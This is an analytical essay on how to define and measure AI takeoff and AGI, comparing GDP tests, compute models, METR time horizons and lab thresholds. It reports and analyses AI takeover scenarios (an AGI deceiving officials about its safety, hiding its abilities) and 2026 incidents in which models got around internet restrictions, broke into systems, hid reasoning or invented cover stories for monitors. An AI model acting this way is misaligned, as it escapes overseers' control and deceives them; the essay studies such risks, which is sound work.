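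Christiano expects a slow takeoff mainly because people can usually build a worse version of something before they build the best one. A somewhat worse AGI would still be enormously useful, so it should change the economy first. History mostly fits this pattern. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, looked for times when world output had doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. He found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, and one of them seems to coincide with the start of farming, among the largest changes in human history. Output estimates for those periods are very rough, so the number of exceptions is uncertain.

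The speed of takeoff affects how people can prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that a slow takeoff would give governments and researchers time to notice what was happening and to test AI systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. In a fast takeoff, any safety methods would have to be ready beforehand.

### Ordinary growth until the end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that superintelligence could kill everyone, thinks the scenario in Christiano's test will not happen. He mainly expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everybody, so world output would never double in a year while people were alive to measure it. He would accept the label "fast takeoff" only if output included whatever the machines did to the solar system afterward.

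Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for this view. Regulation can keep self-driving cars off the roads, and their benefits out of GDP, for years after they work, but it can't delay a catastrophe in the same way. An AI that wanted to overpower people but couldn't yet might also hide its abilities until it could. Yudkowsky also thinks the underlying technology may advance suddenly, as happened with the first working nuclear bomb and with human brains, which can do science although they are built much like chimpanzee brains. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful at every stage.

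The argument from regulation is the strongest objection to a GDP test because it applies even if the technology improves smoothly. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* makes a similar point about housing and medicine, where rules might keep out even very capable AI. It suggests asking which statistic would have shown computers replacing typists, since GDP did not. Deception is a weaker reason to replace GDP with capability tests, because an AI that hid its abilities from the economy could also hide them from its examiners.

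Growth can also jump late without any regulation, deception or sudden breakthrough. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that steadily improving AI may have little effect on the economy until it is close to transforming it. Christiano answers with a simple model in which total output is human output plus AI output. If human output is 1 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was only 1/81, so the total nearly doubled over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output completes that doubling, which makes the takeoff just slow enough to count as slow.

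If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though AI output follows a smooth curve the whole time. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from 0.125 to 1.25, raising the total from 1.125 to 2.25. In the four years before that, AI added only about 12% to total output.

The dividing line in this model is close to a tripling each year, and AI companies' revenue has been growing faster than that. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) estimates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in the part of 2026 it covers. Anthropic's growth later slowed to 47% a quarter, which is still 4.7-fold a year.

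Revenue is a poor measure of AI output, though, because prices can fall while use rises. The model also leaves out the extra output that people produce with AI's help, which would raise GDP before AI could replace anyone and so makes a slow takeoff more likely. Christiano originally gave fast takeoff a 30% chance by this definition. In the same discussion he raised it to between 40% and 50%, but mostly for worlds close to the dividing line, where the test is not very informative because nearly identical futures can fall on opposite sides of it.

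### From 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%

When Tom Davidson modeled AI takeoff for Open Philanthropy, he considered measuring it by the time GDP growth took to rise from 5% to 30% a year. He chose a different measure because bottlenecks might keep GDP growth low or delay it even while AI's abilities grew explosively.

Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritized them. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the tasks. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020, so the percentages can't fall just because automated work becomes cheap. At the starting point, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, whether or not anyone uses it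 that way.

His model turns this into a question about computing:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that going from 20% to 100% requires 10,000 times as much effective compute in the largest training run. If that compute grew about threefold a year, the increase would take eight years. A more careful simulation gives 12 years if AI doesn't help, and about five if AI speeds up research and the economy. The median across many combinations of assumptions is about three years. Davidson's own estimates give a 10% chance that it takes less than four months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 20 years.

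Davidson gives a separate median of five years for tasks in AI software and hardware research. This is longer than his median for the whole economy, but the two periods start at different times. Research may be easier to automate, so AI could already be doing most of it by the time it can do 20% of tasks elsewhere. In that case, the feedback loop would be well under way before the period for the whole economy begins.

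The share of all cognitive tasks that AI could do is hard to check, and counting only tasks that existed in 2020 leaves out new kinds of work. The model also ignores delays between developing AI and deploying it. It is better for reasoning about how fast takeoff might be than for announcing that it has begun.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are easier to observe. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. At 3% annual growth, world output takes almost 80 years to rise tenfold.

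Equal proportional increases in the time horizon are not equally hard, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend is also more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

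A harder problem is that most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Designing a useful evaluation takes judgment, which may be what AI research needs most. A laboratory that chose its experiments well enough to halve the computing needed for each discovery could make twice as many discoveries with the same amount of computing.

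Measurements of real research inside AI companies also give lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded at 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore succeed about half the time on tasks of around two or three hours, which is about a tenth of the best horizon in METR's tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data of this kind that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on tasks that are too tidy. The criticism is fair about the level of ability, but success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which does not suggest that progress is slow.

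### Thresholds at the AI companies

AI companies have also set thresholds for automated research, and these do not involve GDP. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) describes Anthropic's threshold as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework set a higher bar for its most serious level. AI would have to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. A research agent better than any human scientist would also qualify.

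Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its models had not reached the company's threshold. METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup.

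The threshold is almost exactly twice the old rate, so the uncertainty in the estimates affects whether it has been crossed. The main estimate, from an index of benchmark scores, is 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

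Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help competitors go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy. A research threshold can come years earlier than a change in GDP, but unlike GDP, it depends on confidential data and on a company that has an interest in the answer.

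### How long an explosion could stay out of GDP

By November 2026, some people who had defined powerful AI by growth were alarmed for reasons unrelated to growth. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and names METR's report as the most influential new evidence. Christiano also expects very rapid progress very soon, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. If that progress made growth explode in 2028, takeoff would almost certainly be fast by Christiano's own test, because after three years of 3% growth, world output would have to grow by about 83% in 2027 to complete a four-year doubling in time.

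The past year is a small example of AI research speeding up without GDP growth doing the same. If METR is right, Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace while forecasters expected US economic growth to change very little. Nobody could have inferred the speedup from economic statistics. It fell short of an intelligence explosion, though, and METR heard that AI mostly assisted researchers rather than working alone.

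One reason is that statisticians value the research a company does for itself at what it costs. If a laboratory makes two years of progress in one year on the same budget, GDP includes only the budget. The benefits appear later, when customers use the improved models, and diffusion lag delays them further. Explosive growth may also depend on robots that build more robots, as in Trammell's forecast, and even an AI that has improved itself many times over would first have to be deployed in factories.

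Experiments could slow the feedback loop long before it reached that stage. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes time and computing power however clever the researcher is. Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet progress only doubled, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, but the same gap would appear if AI sped up only some of the work. If AI did tasks that used to take 55% of research time 12 times as fast, while everything else, such as waiting for experiments, took as long as before, the pace of research would double. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, the pace would rise only 2.2-fold.

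METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in computing, experiments or data that would prevent faster progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, since its understanding changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the details. If AI learned to choose experiments better than people, any limit computing places on progress would also be less restrictive.

A shortage of experiments might stop an intelligence explosion rather than make it visible in GDP. If companies respond to the shortage by building more data centers, that spending adds to GDP and so connects the explosion to it. Investors or customers have to pay for the chips and electricity, and customers will keep paying only if AI is useful to them.

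Even this connection is weak at first. Suppose US laboratories spend $50 billion a year on computing for research, and each doubling in the pace of research requires twice as much. After three doublings they would be spending an extra $350 billion a year, about 1.2% of a $30 trillion economy, and imported chips would reduce the effect on GDP. Spread over a few years, a change of that size could easily be mistaken for an ordinary investment boom. After six doublings the extra spending would be obvious, at more than 10% of the economy, but AI research would by then be 64 times as fast as at the start.

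## Whether control could be lost before growth speeds up

If AI research can speed up for years before GDP does, people might lose control of AI during those years, while the economy still looked normal. *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that this is a serious possibility. Kokotajlo focuses on the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, though the harm itself could come later. The point of no return might be the day a company deploys a dangerous system, the day it finishes training one, or a day years earlier when things start to go wrong because of weaker AI. More likely, it would be a long period in which people gradually lose influence.

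His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Over the next couple of decades, only advances in AI are likely to make world output grow much faster. (He considers fusion power, space mining and 3D printing, and doubts that any of them would do it.)
2. Advances in AI would also cause the point of no return.
3. The abilities that speed up growth may differ from the abilities that bring about the point of no return.
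4. Each effect follows the abilities behind it after a delay, and the two delays may differ.
5. So neither event tells us when the other will happen, unless someone can show that the abilities arrive together and the delays match.
6. There are several ways for the point of no return to come first.
7. So it may well come before growth speeds up.

Suppose that in 2030 AI gains the abilities needed to speed up growth, but building factories and winning customers takes another eight years. Suppose also that AI doesn't gain the abilities needed to win a political struggle until 2033, but then wins within a year. The point of no return comes in 2034 and faster growth in 2038, even though the economically useful abilities arrived first.

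The first five steps are weak claims, so they are hard to dispute. They would also hold if growth sped up before control was lost, and Kokotajlo agrees that this might happen, even by years. The conclusion therefore depends on the sixth step. He describes eight kinds of scenario, adds a ninth for anything he missed, and points out that a longer list makes it more likely that at least one happens. How much more likely depends on the probability of each scenario, which he doesn't give. Eight independent scenarios with a 5% chance each would give a 34% chance of at least one, but with a 1% chance each, only 8%. Several of his scenarios also overlap.

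### An AI too expensive to replace workers

Kokotajlo writes that new AI abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems and become cheaper later. To speed up the whole economy, AI would have to replace many workers, so it would have to cost less than they do. But a single copy might be enough to be the power behind a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day.

At $365 million a year, an employer who pays office workers $100,000 each would have to replace about 3,650 of them with one copy to break even. But a government could afford that price for an exceptionally good adviser without much trouble.

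In a longer version of the story, a government takes over the country's main computing centers and builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is worse than people at handling objects but better at science and at predicting human behavior. If an office worker costs $50 an hour, the AGI's price has to fall 200-fold before the AGI can compete. Even if the price fell by two-thirds every year, that would take almost five years, and the AGI could be advising ministers during that time.

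Kokotajlo thinks an AGI could take control without a robot army if it neutralized its opposition, which he describes as a small group of researchers who write blog posts about the danger. If the method meant to make the AGI safe had failed, the AGI would only have to persuade officials that the method had worked, and plenty of respected people would already be telling them so. Growth would then speed up gradually as costs fell, so takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's test, even though people would have lost their chance to prepare before growth changed at all.

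The weak part of this scenario is the AGI's mix of skills. A system that could outwit a government could probably also do drug or chip design worth far more than $10,000 an hour, so somebody would notice its abilities in a company's or agency's results, even if they weren't visible in GDP for years.

### Powerful AI that nobody sells

Kokotajlo also imagines a sort of cold war in which the superpowers keep most of the world's best AI research to themselves. In that scenario, the technology could accelerate growth but doesn't, because it is not for sale.

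Something similar may be starting for a different reason. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than anything they sell and are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. People at the companies are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones.

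Kokotajlo's scenario requires developers to hold back their best systems for years, and no company has announced such a policy. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to give itself more time to meet its safety criteria, but released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. A delay of a few months would hardly affect growth.

If laboratories stopped selling their best models, the effect on GDP could be very different from the effect on danger. A laboratory could still use its best model for AI research, so capability would keep rising while customers saw nothing new. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

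### European conquest and world output

Kokotajlo uses the European empires as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans from forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. He thinks that by then, non-Europeans could do little to stop European dominance. Yet world output still seemed to be on the same path it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Conquest could also be quick, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

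A reader objected in the comments that growth was already unusual by 1700 in the countries that mattered. The reader used population figures, which are a reasonable substitute for output where living standards changed slowly.

| Period | UK population growth per year | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

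Even growth of 0.14% a year was fast by earlier standards. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, whereas common estimates are closer to 50-fold. Someone who watched Britain instead of the world could therefore have noticed a change well before 1700. Spain fits the reader's case less well, since it built the larger empire in the 16th century but its growth barely changed.

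Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output. He also accepted that the example supports his argument less than he had thought. He did not accept that the example fails, because the conquests still came before anyone could be sure that growth had changed.

The reader then rescaled the history to modern growth rates. US output would double in 15 years (4.7% growth a year), then again in 7 (10.4% a year), and observers would agree that something new was happening only toward the end of the second doubling. Growth would therefore reach Nadella's 10% threshold at about the time when, on Kokotajlo's reading of history, it was already too late. A threshold of 4% or 5% in the leading country, sustained for several years, might have worked.

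The example also fits some places much better than others. China and most of India, which together had about half of the world's people, were still independent in 1700. Britain's conquest of India and its wars against China came after 1750, when industry was developing or already well established. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such comparisons, partly because it is unclear what in the history of empires would correspond to an AI that escapes its makers' control. The conquests show that a large shift in power can come before a large change in growth, but one case can't show how often that happens.

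### Imperfect proxies and useful applications

Critics could say that any proxy for the point of no return will be imperfect, and that world output is at least concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo replies that a vague definition of what we care about is better than a precise definition of something else.

He would therefore measure takeoff speed by conditions before the point of no return. In his sense, takeoff is slower if smaller failures come first and people can learn from them, if the leading systems differ from one another, if many people are alarmed, if many projects are close to the lead, and if the world is already changing in strange ways. These conditions need not occur together, so a takeoff could be slow in some respects and fast in others.

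The point of no return is a useful concept for someone deciding how to prepare. It is much less useful to a forecaster, because people might still disagree years later about whether it had passed. The growth test can at least be settled, though it may measure the wrong thing.

Another objection is that useful applications of AI should come before dangerous ones, since there are many more ways to be useful than to take over a country. If so, a lack of major applications suggests the danger is still some way off. That was a reasonable argument in 2020, but by late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in about $27 billion a quarter, so people can no longer point to a lack of applications for reassurance.

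The same objection can be used to defend GDP as a test, if one expects those useful applications to raise growth before anything goes badly wrong. Kokotajlo answers that a few applications are not enough, because growth speeds up only when AI automates an unusually large share of human work, perhaps 30%. By then, he argues, AI may also have automated enough to make possible at least one route to the point of no return.

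The Anthropic Institute's scenarios give this answer some support. In the middle scenario, AI can do 30% of all tasks, but growth reaches only 5.4% because people use it for far fewer. The answer is weaker if firms adopt AI very quickly. Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to speed up first, because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products.

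### Market value as a proxy

Kokotajlo considers replacing GDP with the market value of the leading AI projects. He calls it "a significantly better proxy", although he told a reader that it is not a great one. Share prices reflect profits that investors expect years from now, so they can rise before AI is widely adopted or its effects appear in official statistics.

The past month shows that advantage. Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market, November 19, worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). US economic growth gave no sign of anything so unusual, but share prices at least showed that investors expected AI to become enormously valuable.

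But share prices also moved far too much to be used to date anything. Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week. By December 4 they stood about 45% above it, according to the magazine's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Anthropic's value therefore rose from under $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion in at most about two weeks. METR's time horizons, which double every 3.6 months, grow by only about 9% in that time.

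Share prices also respond to things that have little to do with AI's capabilities. The Nasdaq, a stock index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) mentions worries about financing, about returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the construction of data centers. A test that used market value as a proxy for capability would have wrongly shown a sudden drop in capability that day.

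Averaging prices over a year would remove much of this noise, but it would leave a worse problem. Share prices reflect what shareholders expect to earn, and they earn nothing in a future where people have lost control. A simple formula for a company's value is

V = (1 − p) × G

where p is the chance of losing control and G is what the company is worth if people stay in control. Suppose that better AI doubles G from $1 trillion to $2 trillion and raises p from 5% to 30%. The company's value rises from $0.95 trillion to $1.4 trillion, so investors celebrate a gain of 47% while the danger has become six times as great.

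The proxy also fails in Kokotajlo's own scenarios. A secret government project has no share price, and a company's shares would probably fall if it stopped selling its best models because they were too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that AI companies' valuations may depend partly on promises to deliver AGI. If so, the people who make those promises can influence the proxy.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case that people can stay in control

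Narayanan and Kapoor see the danger very differently in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), where they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone could see when the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb had immediate consequences. They expect neither to be true of AGI, because they think no level of capability has special significance and the effects of AI will take decades to spread through society.

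They think arguments about catastrophe confuse capability with power. Capability is the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and it belongs to the AI system. Power is the ability to change the environment, and it depends on what people connect the system to and allow it to do. In Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI", for example, they classify proving unsolved theorems and writing good novels as capabilities. They classify taking actions on the internet, ordering materials and giving people directions as forms of power, which an AI has only if its surroundings provide them.

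Narayanan and Kapoor argue that however capable AI becomes, people can choose to keep it as a tool under human oversight. They expect companies to have strong business reasons not to deploy AI without proper supervision, and say governments can add regulation where those reasons are too weak. They say this has been the pattern for products from self-driving cars to AI assistants, and they see no reason for it to reverse when AI crosses some threshold labelled AGI. They therefore reject the idea of a critical point after which people can no longer stay in control.

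Slow diffusion supports this argument because each step in adopting AI gives people a chance to notice problems. Society will also refuse to allow some uses of AI. For example, an AI can't fully replace a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that society won't.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also doubt the cold war scenario. They think keeping the important methods secret is not feasible, because hundreds of thousands of people know how to develop AI, most of them in private companies. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could keep powerful AI to themselves for many years. But it also makes control harder, because if every advance spreads within a year, it isn't enough for the most careful laboratory to contain its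 own models.

They are least certain about self-improving AI. They expect bottlenecks to limit it, but admit that they could be wrong and that unlimited self-improvement might have sudden effects even if diffusion stays slow, so they support early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI would not help, since either AGI or self-improvement could exist without the other.

### The premise that divides them

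Narayanan and Kapoor, like Kokotajlo, expect economic growth to respond slowly to advances in AI, and none of them would treat a company's announcement of AGI as a useful warning. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow diffusion gives people time to adjust, but Kokotajlo thinks it could mean that economic figures show little change until it is too late to adjust.

They disagree about whether AI can gain dangerous power only through wide deployment that society controls. If so, AI will gain it through thousands of decisions by separate organizations over decades, and people can reverse the bad ones. In Kokotajlo's scenarios, an AI needs the trust of only a few people in one government or laboratory, or it takes access nobody meant to give it. Either could happen before most firms adopt AI.

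People might also decide not to keep AI under control, even if they always could. A laboratory that fears a rival could give its AI more access than is wise, and officials could accept an AI's assurance that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on business incentives and regulation to prevent this. In Kokotajlo's story about the expensive adviser, officials could restrict the AGI but become convinced that they don't need to.

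Part of the disagreement is about how AI learns. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organizations, and that this limits the speed of progress. Cotra asks whether AI might instead learn in areas where data is easy to collect and apply those skills elsewhere.

Narayanan's speed limit is plausible for travel booking or accounting. It seems much less likely to apply to breaking into computer systems, because a model can practice that repeatedly in a laboratory, and a program can check whether each attempt worked. A dangerous skill could therefore develop faster than many profitable ones. Political persuasion is probably in between, since an AI can practice on volunteers but not on a head of government.

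### Control problems inside laboratories in 2026

Serious control problems were not rare in unreleased models in 2026, although they should have been if dangerous power comes only with wide deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed, so the company paused access to it.

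Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to systems too, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but they did not technically escape, because the company had mistakenly given them internet access.

In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It announced the pause in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. The company wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new procedure under which staff who receive an alert must pause the run immediately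 if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The next incident came on September 20, when a research model was doing a search exercise that should have given it no access to the live internet. When its searches failed, it got around the restrictions, reached an outside chatbot and sent it 18 requests for help with the task. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic shutoff did not work, and that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after an alert, five times as long as the August procedure allowed.

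OpenAI had made a safety case for this training, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable. The argument depended on the assumptions that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. After the incident, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

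Training resumed on October 1 with no internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had other AI agents look for weaknesses in the services that still connected its training environments to the outside, and the agents found some in almost every service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. METR and the safety organization Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed the flaws that affected its safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

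These events are evidence against the idea that an AI has only the power people choose to give it. OpenAI chose not to give the September model internet access, but the model got some anyway. Nobody had adopted it, bought it or built a product on it, and nothing about it could have appeared in GDP.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the model succeeded because of a configuration error, which people can correct by designing the environment better. OpenAI noticed, stopped the run and cut the connection. The model was also trying to finish a search exercise, and asking a chatbot for help is far less serious than taking over a political faction. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general cited 80 incidents as showing a "loss of control" when the state sued OpenAI in November. The September incident does not meet the stricter definition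 of loss of control, because people were still able to stop the model.

Both readings fit what happened, so which one is right matters less than whether people would notice a better attempt. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. One researcher expects models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully". If the researcher is right, safe environments get harder to design as models become more capable, and capability and power are harder to separate than Narayanan and Kapoor think.

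OpenAI has already moved its safety requirements to an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the incident, argues that companies should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which can be long before a product exists. OpenAI has also agreed to give four outside organizations access to its internal models and systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether the models, including some unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.

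## Whether economic definitions draw attention away from loss of control

The control problems of 2026 happened inside laboratories, where no economic test could detect them. Some critics go further and think that economic ways of describing AGI discourage people from looking there at all. That is a claim about people and institutions, so evidence can count for or against it. In full, it runs roughly as follows:

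1. The definition of AGI that people use steers their attention, and with it money and rules.
2. Economic definitions make AGI look like a product or an event in the labor market.
3. People ask whether a product will sell and who will lose work to it. They seldom ask whether anyone will be able to stop it.
4. So where economic definitions prevail, fewer people ask whether humans could control an AGI.

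Economic definitions might draw some attention away from loss of control, or they might keep it off the agenda altogether. The second claim is stronger and much easier to refute.

### Economists and the word "capital"

Steven Byrnes, whose comparison of AGIs with immigrants Patel borrowed, comes closest to making this argument in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*. He regards AGI as a new intelligent species. In his account, people who have seen films about robots or know the history of colonialism ask sensible questions about such a species, such as what its motives will be, who will have the hard power, and whether it might turn on us once it is stronger. Economics courses then teach them to class AGI as "capital", along with injection-molding machines, and they stop asking these questions because nobody worries about the motives of such machines.

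Byrnes also blames other habits of thought, including the use of GDP growth as a proxy for change. Economics students learn that trade is better than isolation, but hear less about cases where killing people and taking their things is more profitable than trading with them. They also learn to expect markets to settle at some price. In a labor market, wages need not collapse as the population grows, because more people find more work worth doing. In a product market, each unit gets cheaper to make as producers gain experience. AGI would have both properties, and Byrnes expects the resulting growth to feed on itself without reaching an equilibrium.

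Byrnes's evidence is what economists write and tell him. Readers who commented on his essay disagreed about the cause. One economist wrote that colleagues grasp the possible consequences of AGI less well than random people do. Another commenter replied that most academics in every field doubt that superintelligence will come soon, so economics courses can't be the reason. Byrnes accepted that computer scientists and neuroscientists make similar mistakes, and added that military people tend to treat AGI as just another weapon. If he is right about these other groups, an economic definition reflects one profession's blind spot, and a definition from another profession would have its own.

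*Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* objects more specifically that most economic models assume secure property rights. Property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so these models also assume something about who holds power. The essay criticizes Trammell, for example, who expects most people to live on investments or redistributed money after full automation. That forecast holds only if courts and police can still enforce people's claims on the machines. Each additional assumption like this makes an analysis less likely to hold. If it needs ten independent assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, there is only a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) that all ten are right.

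A reader objected that some well-known predictions, such as explosive growth and a shrinking labor share, survive the criticism. This seems right, because who holds power affects how much an economy produces less than it affects whether people benefit. Still, the essay supports part of the argument, because a model that assumes secure property can't show a loss of control.

But the fault lies in the model, and a different economic model can raise the question of control directly. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI is driving the cost of measurable work toward zero, so the main constraint becomes people's capacity to verify the results. People must be able to notice when a system is doing harm in order to control it, so this analysis of costs leads to a question about control.

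Not all economic definitions make AGI look harmless. The comparison with a word processor, which 4gravitons used to defend the economic reading, fits the second premise well, because nobody doubts that people can switch off a word processor. But METR quotes an older definition, from work on international security, that covers AI usable in "industrial or military operations" wherever human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Open Philanthropy's contest added "strategically" valuable tasks to economically valuable ones. In both cases, a word or two brought power into a definition based on usefulness. OpenAI's economic definition appears in a Charter that also warns of a race with no time for safety precautions.

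### Who writes the definitions and who gains

The first premise would be most worrying if the people who define AGI gained from steering attention away from danger. Aguilera Briones proposes "definitional sovereignty" as a way to think about the power to define AGI. A country has it when its institutions can set, contest and certify the test for a disputed category such as AGI, and answer to the public for how they do it.

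Most countries are "definition-takers", which buy and regulate AI by tests that others wrote. The nineteen Latin American countries in one regional index produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of its AI investment. If such a country adopts a foreign index of "AI maturity", it may spend scarce public money raising its score on someone else's idea of progress. A government could employ analysts to dispute an imported test where it fits badly, which is much cheaper than building data centers, or it could take a seat on the bodies that set standards. Aguilera Briones doesn't want every country to write its own tests, and letting an unaccountable ministry or national champion write them wouldn't help either.

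OpenAI's Charter does poorly on the paper's checks of who writes, certifies and revises a definition. OpenAI wrote the definition, has a stake in it and can revise it internally. No one is assigned to certify that a system meets it, and outsiders can't appeal. Aguilera Briones notes that the company could gain from either verdict. An early arrival of AGI helps it raise money, while a late one delays regulation and, when the AGI clause was in force, affected rights worth billions.

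That is a good reason to distrust OpenAI as a judge of when AGI has arrived. It is weaker support for the attention argument, because definitions based on danger have the same conflict of interest. Anthropic's scaling policy and OpenAI's preparedness framework set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and each company wrote its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them.

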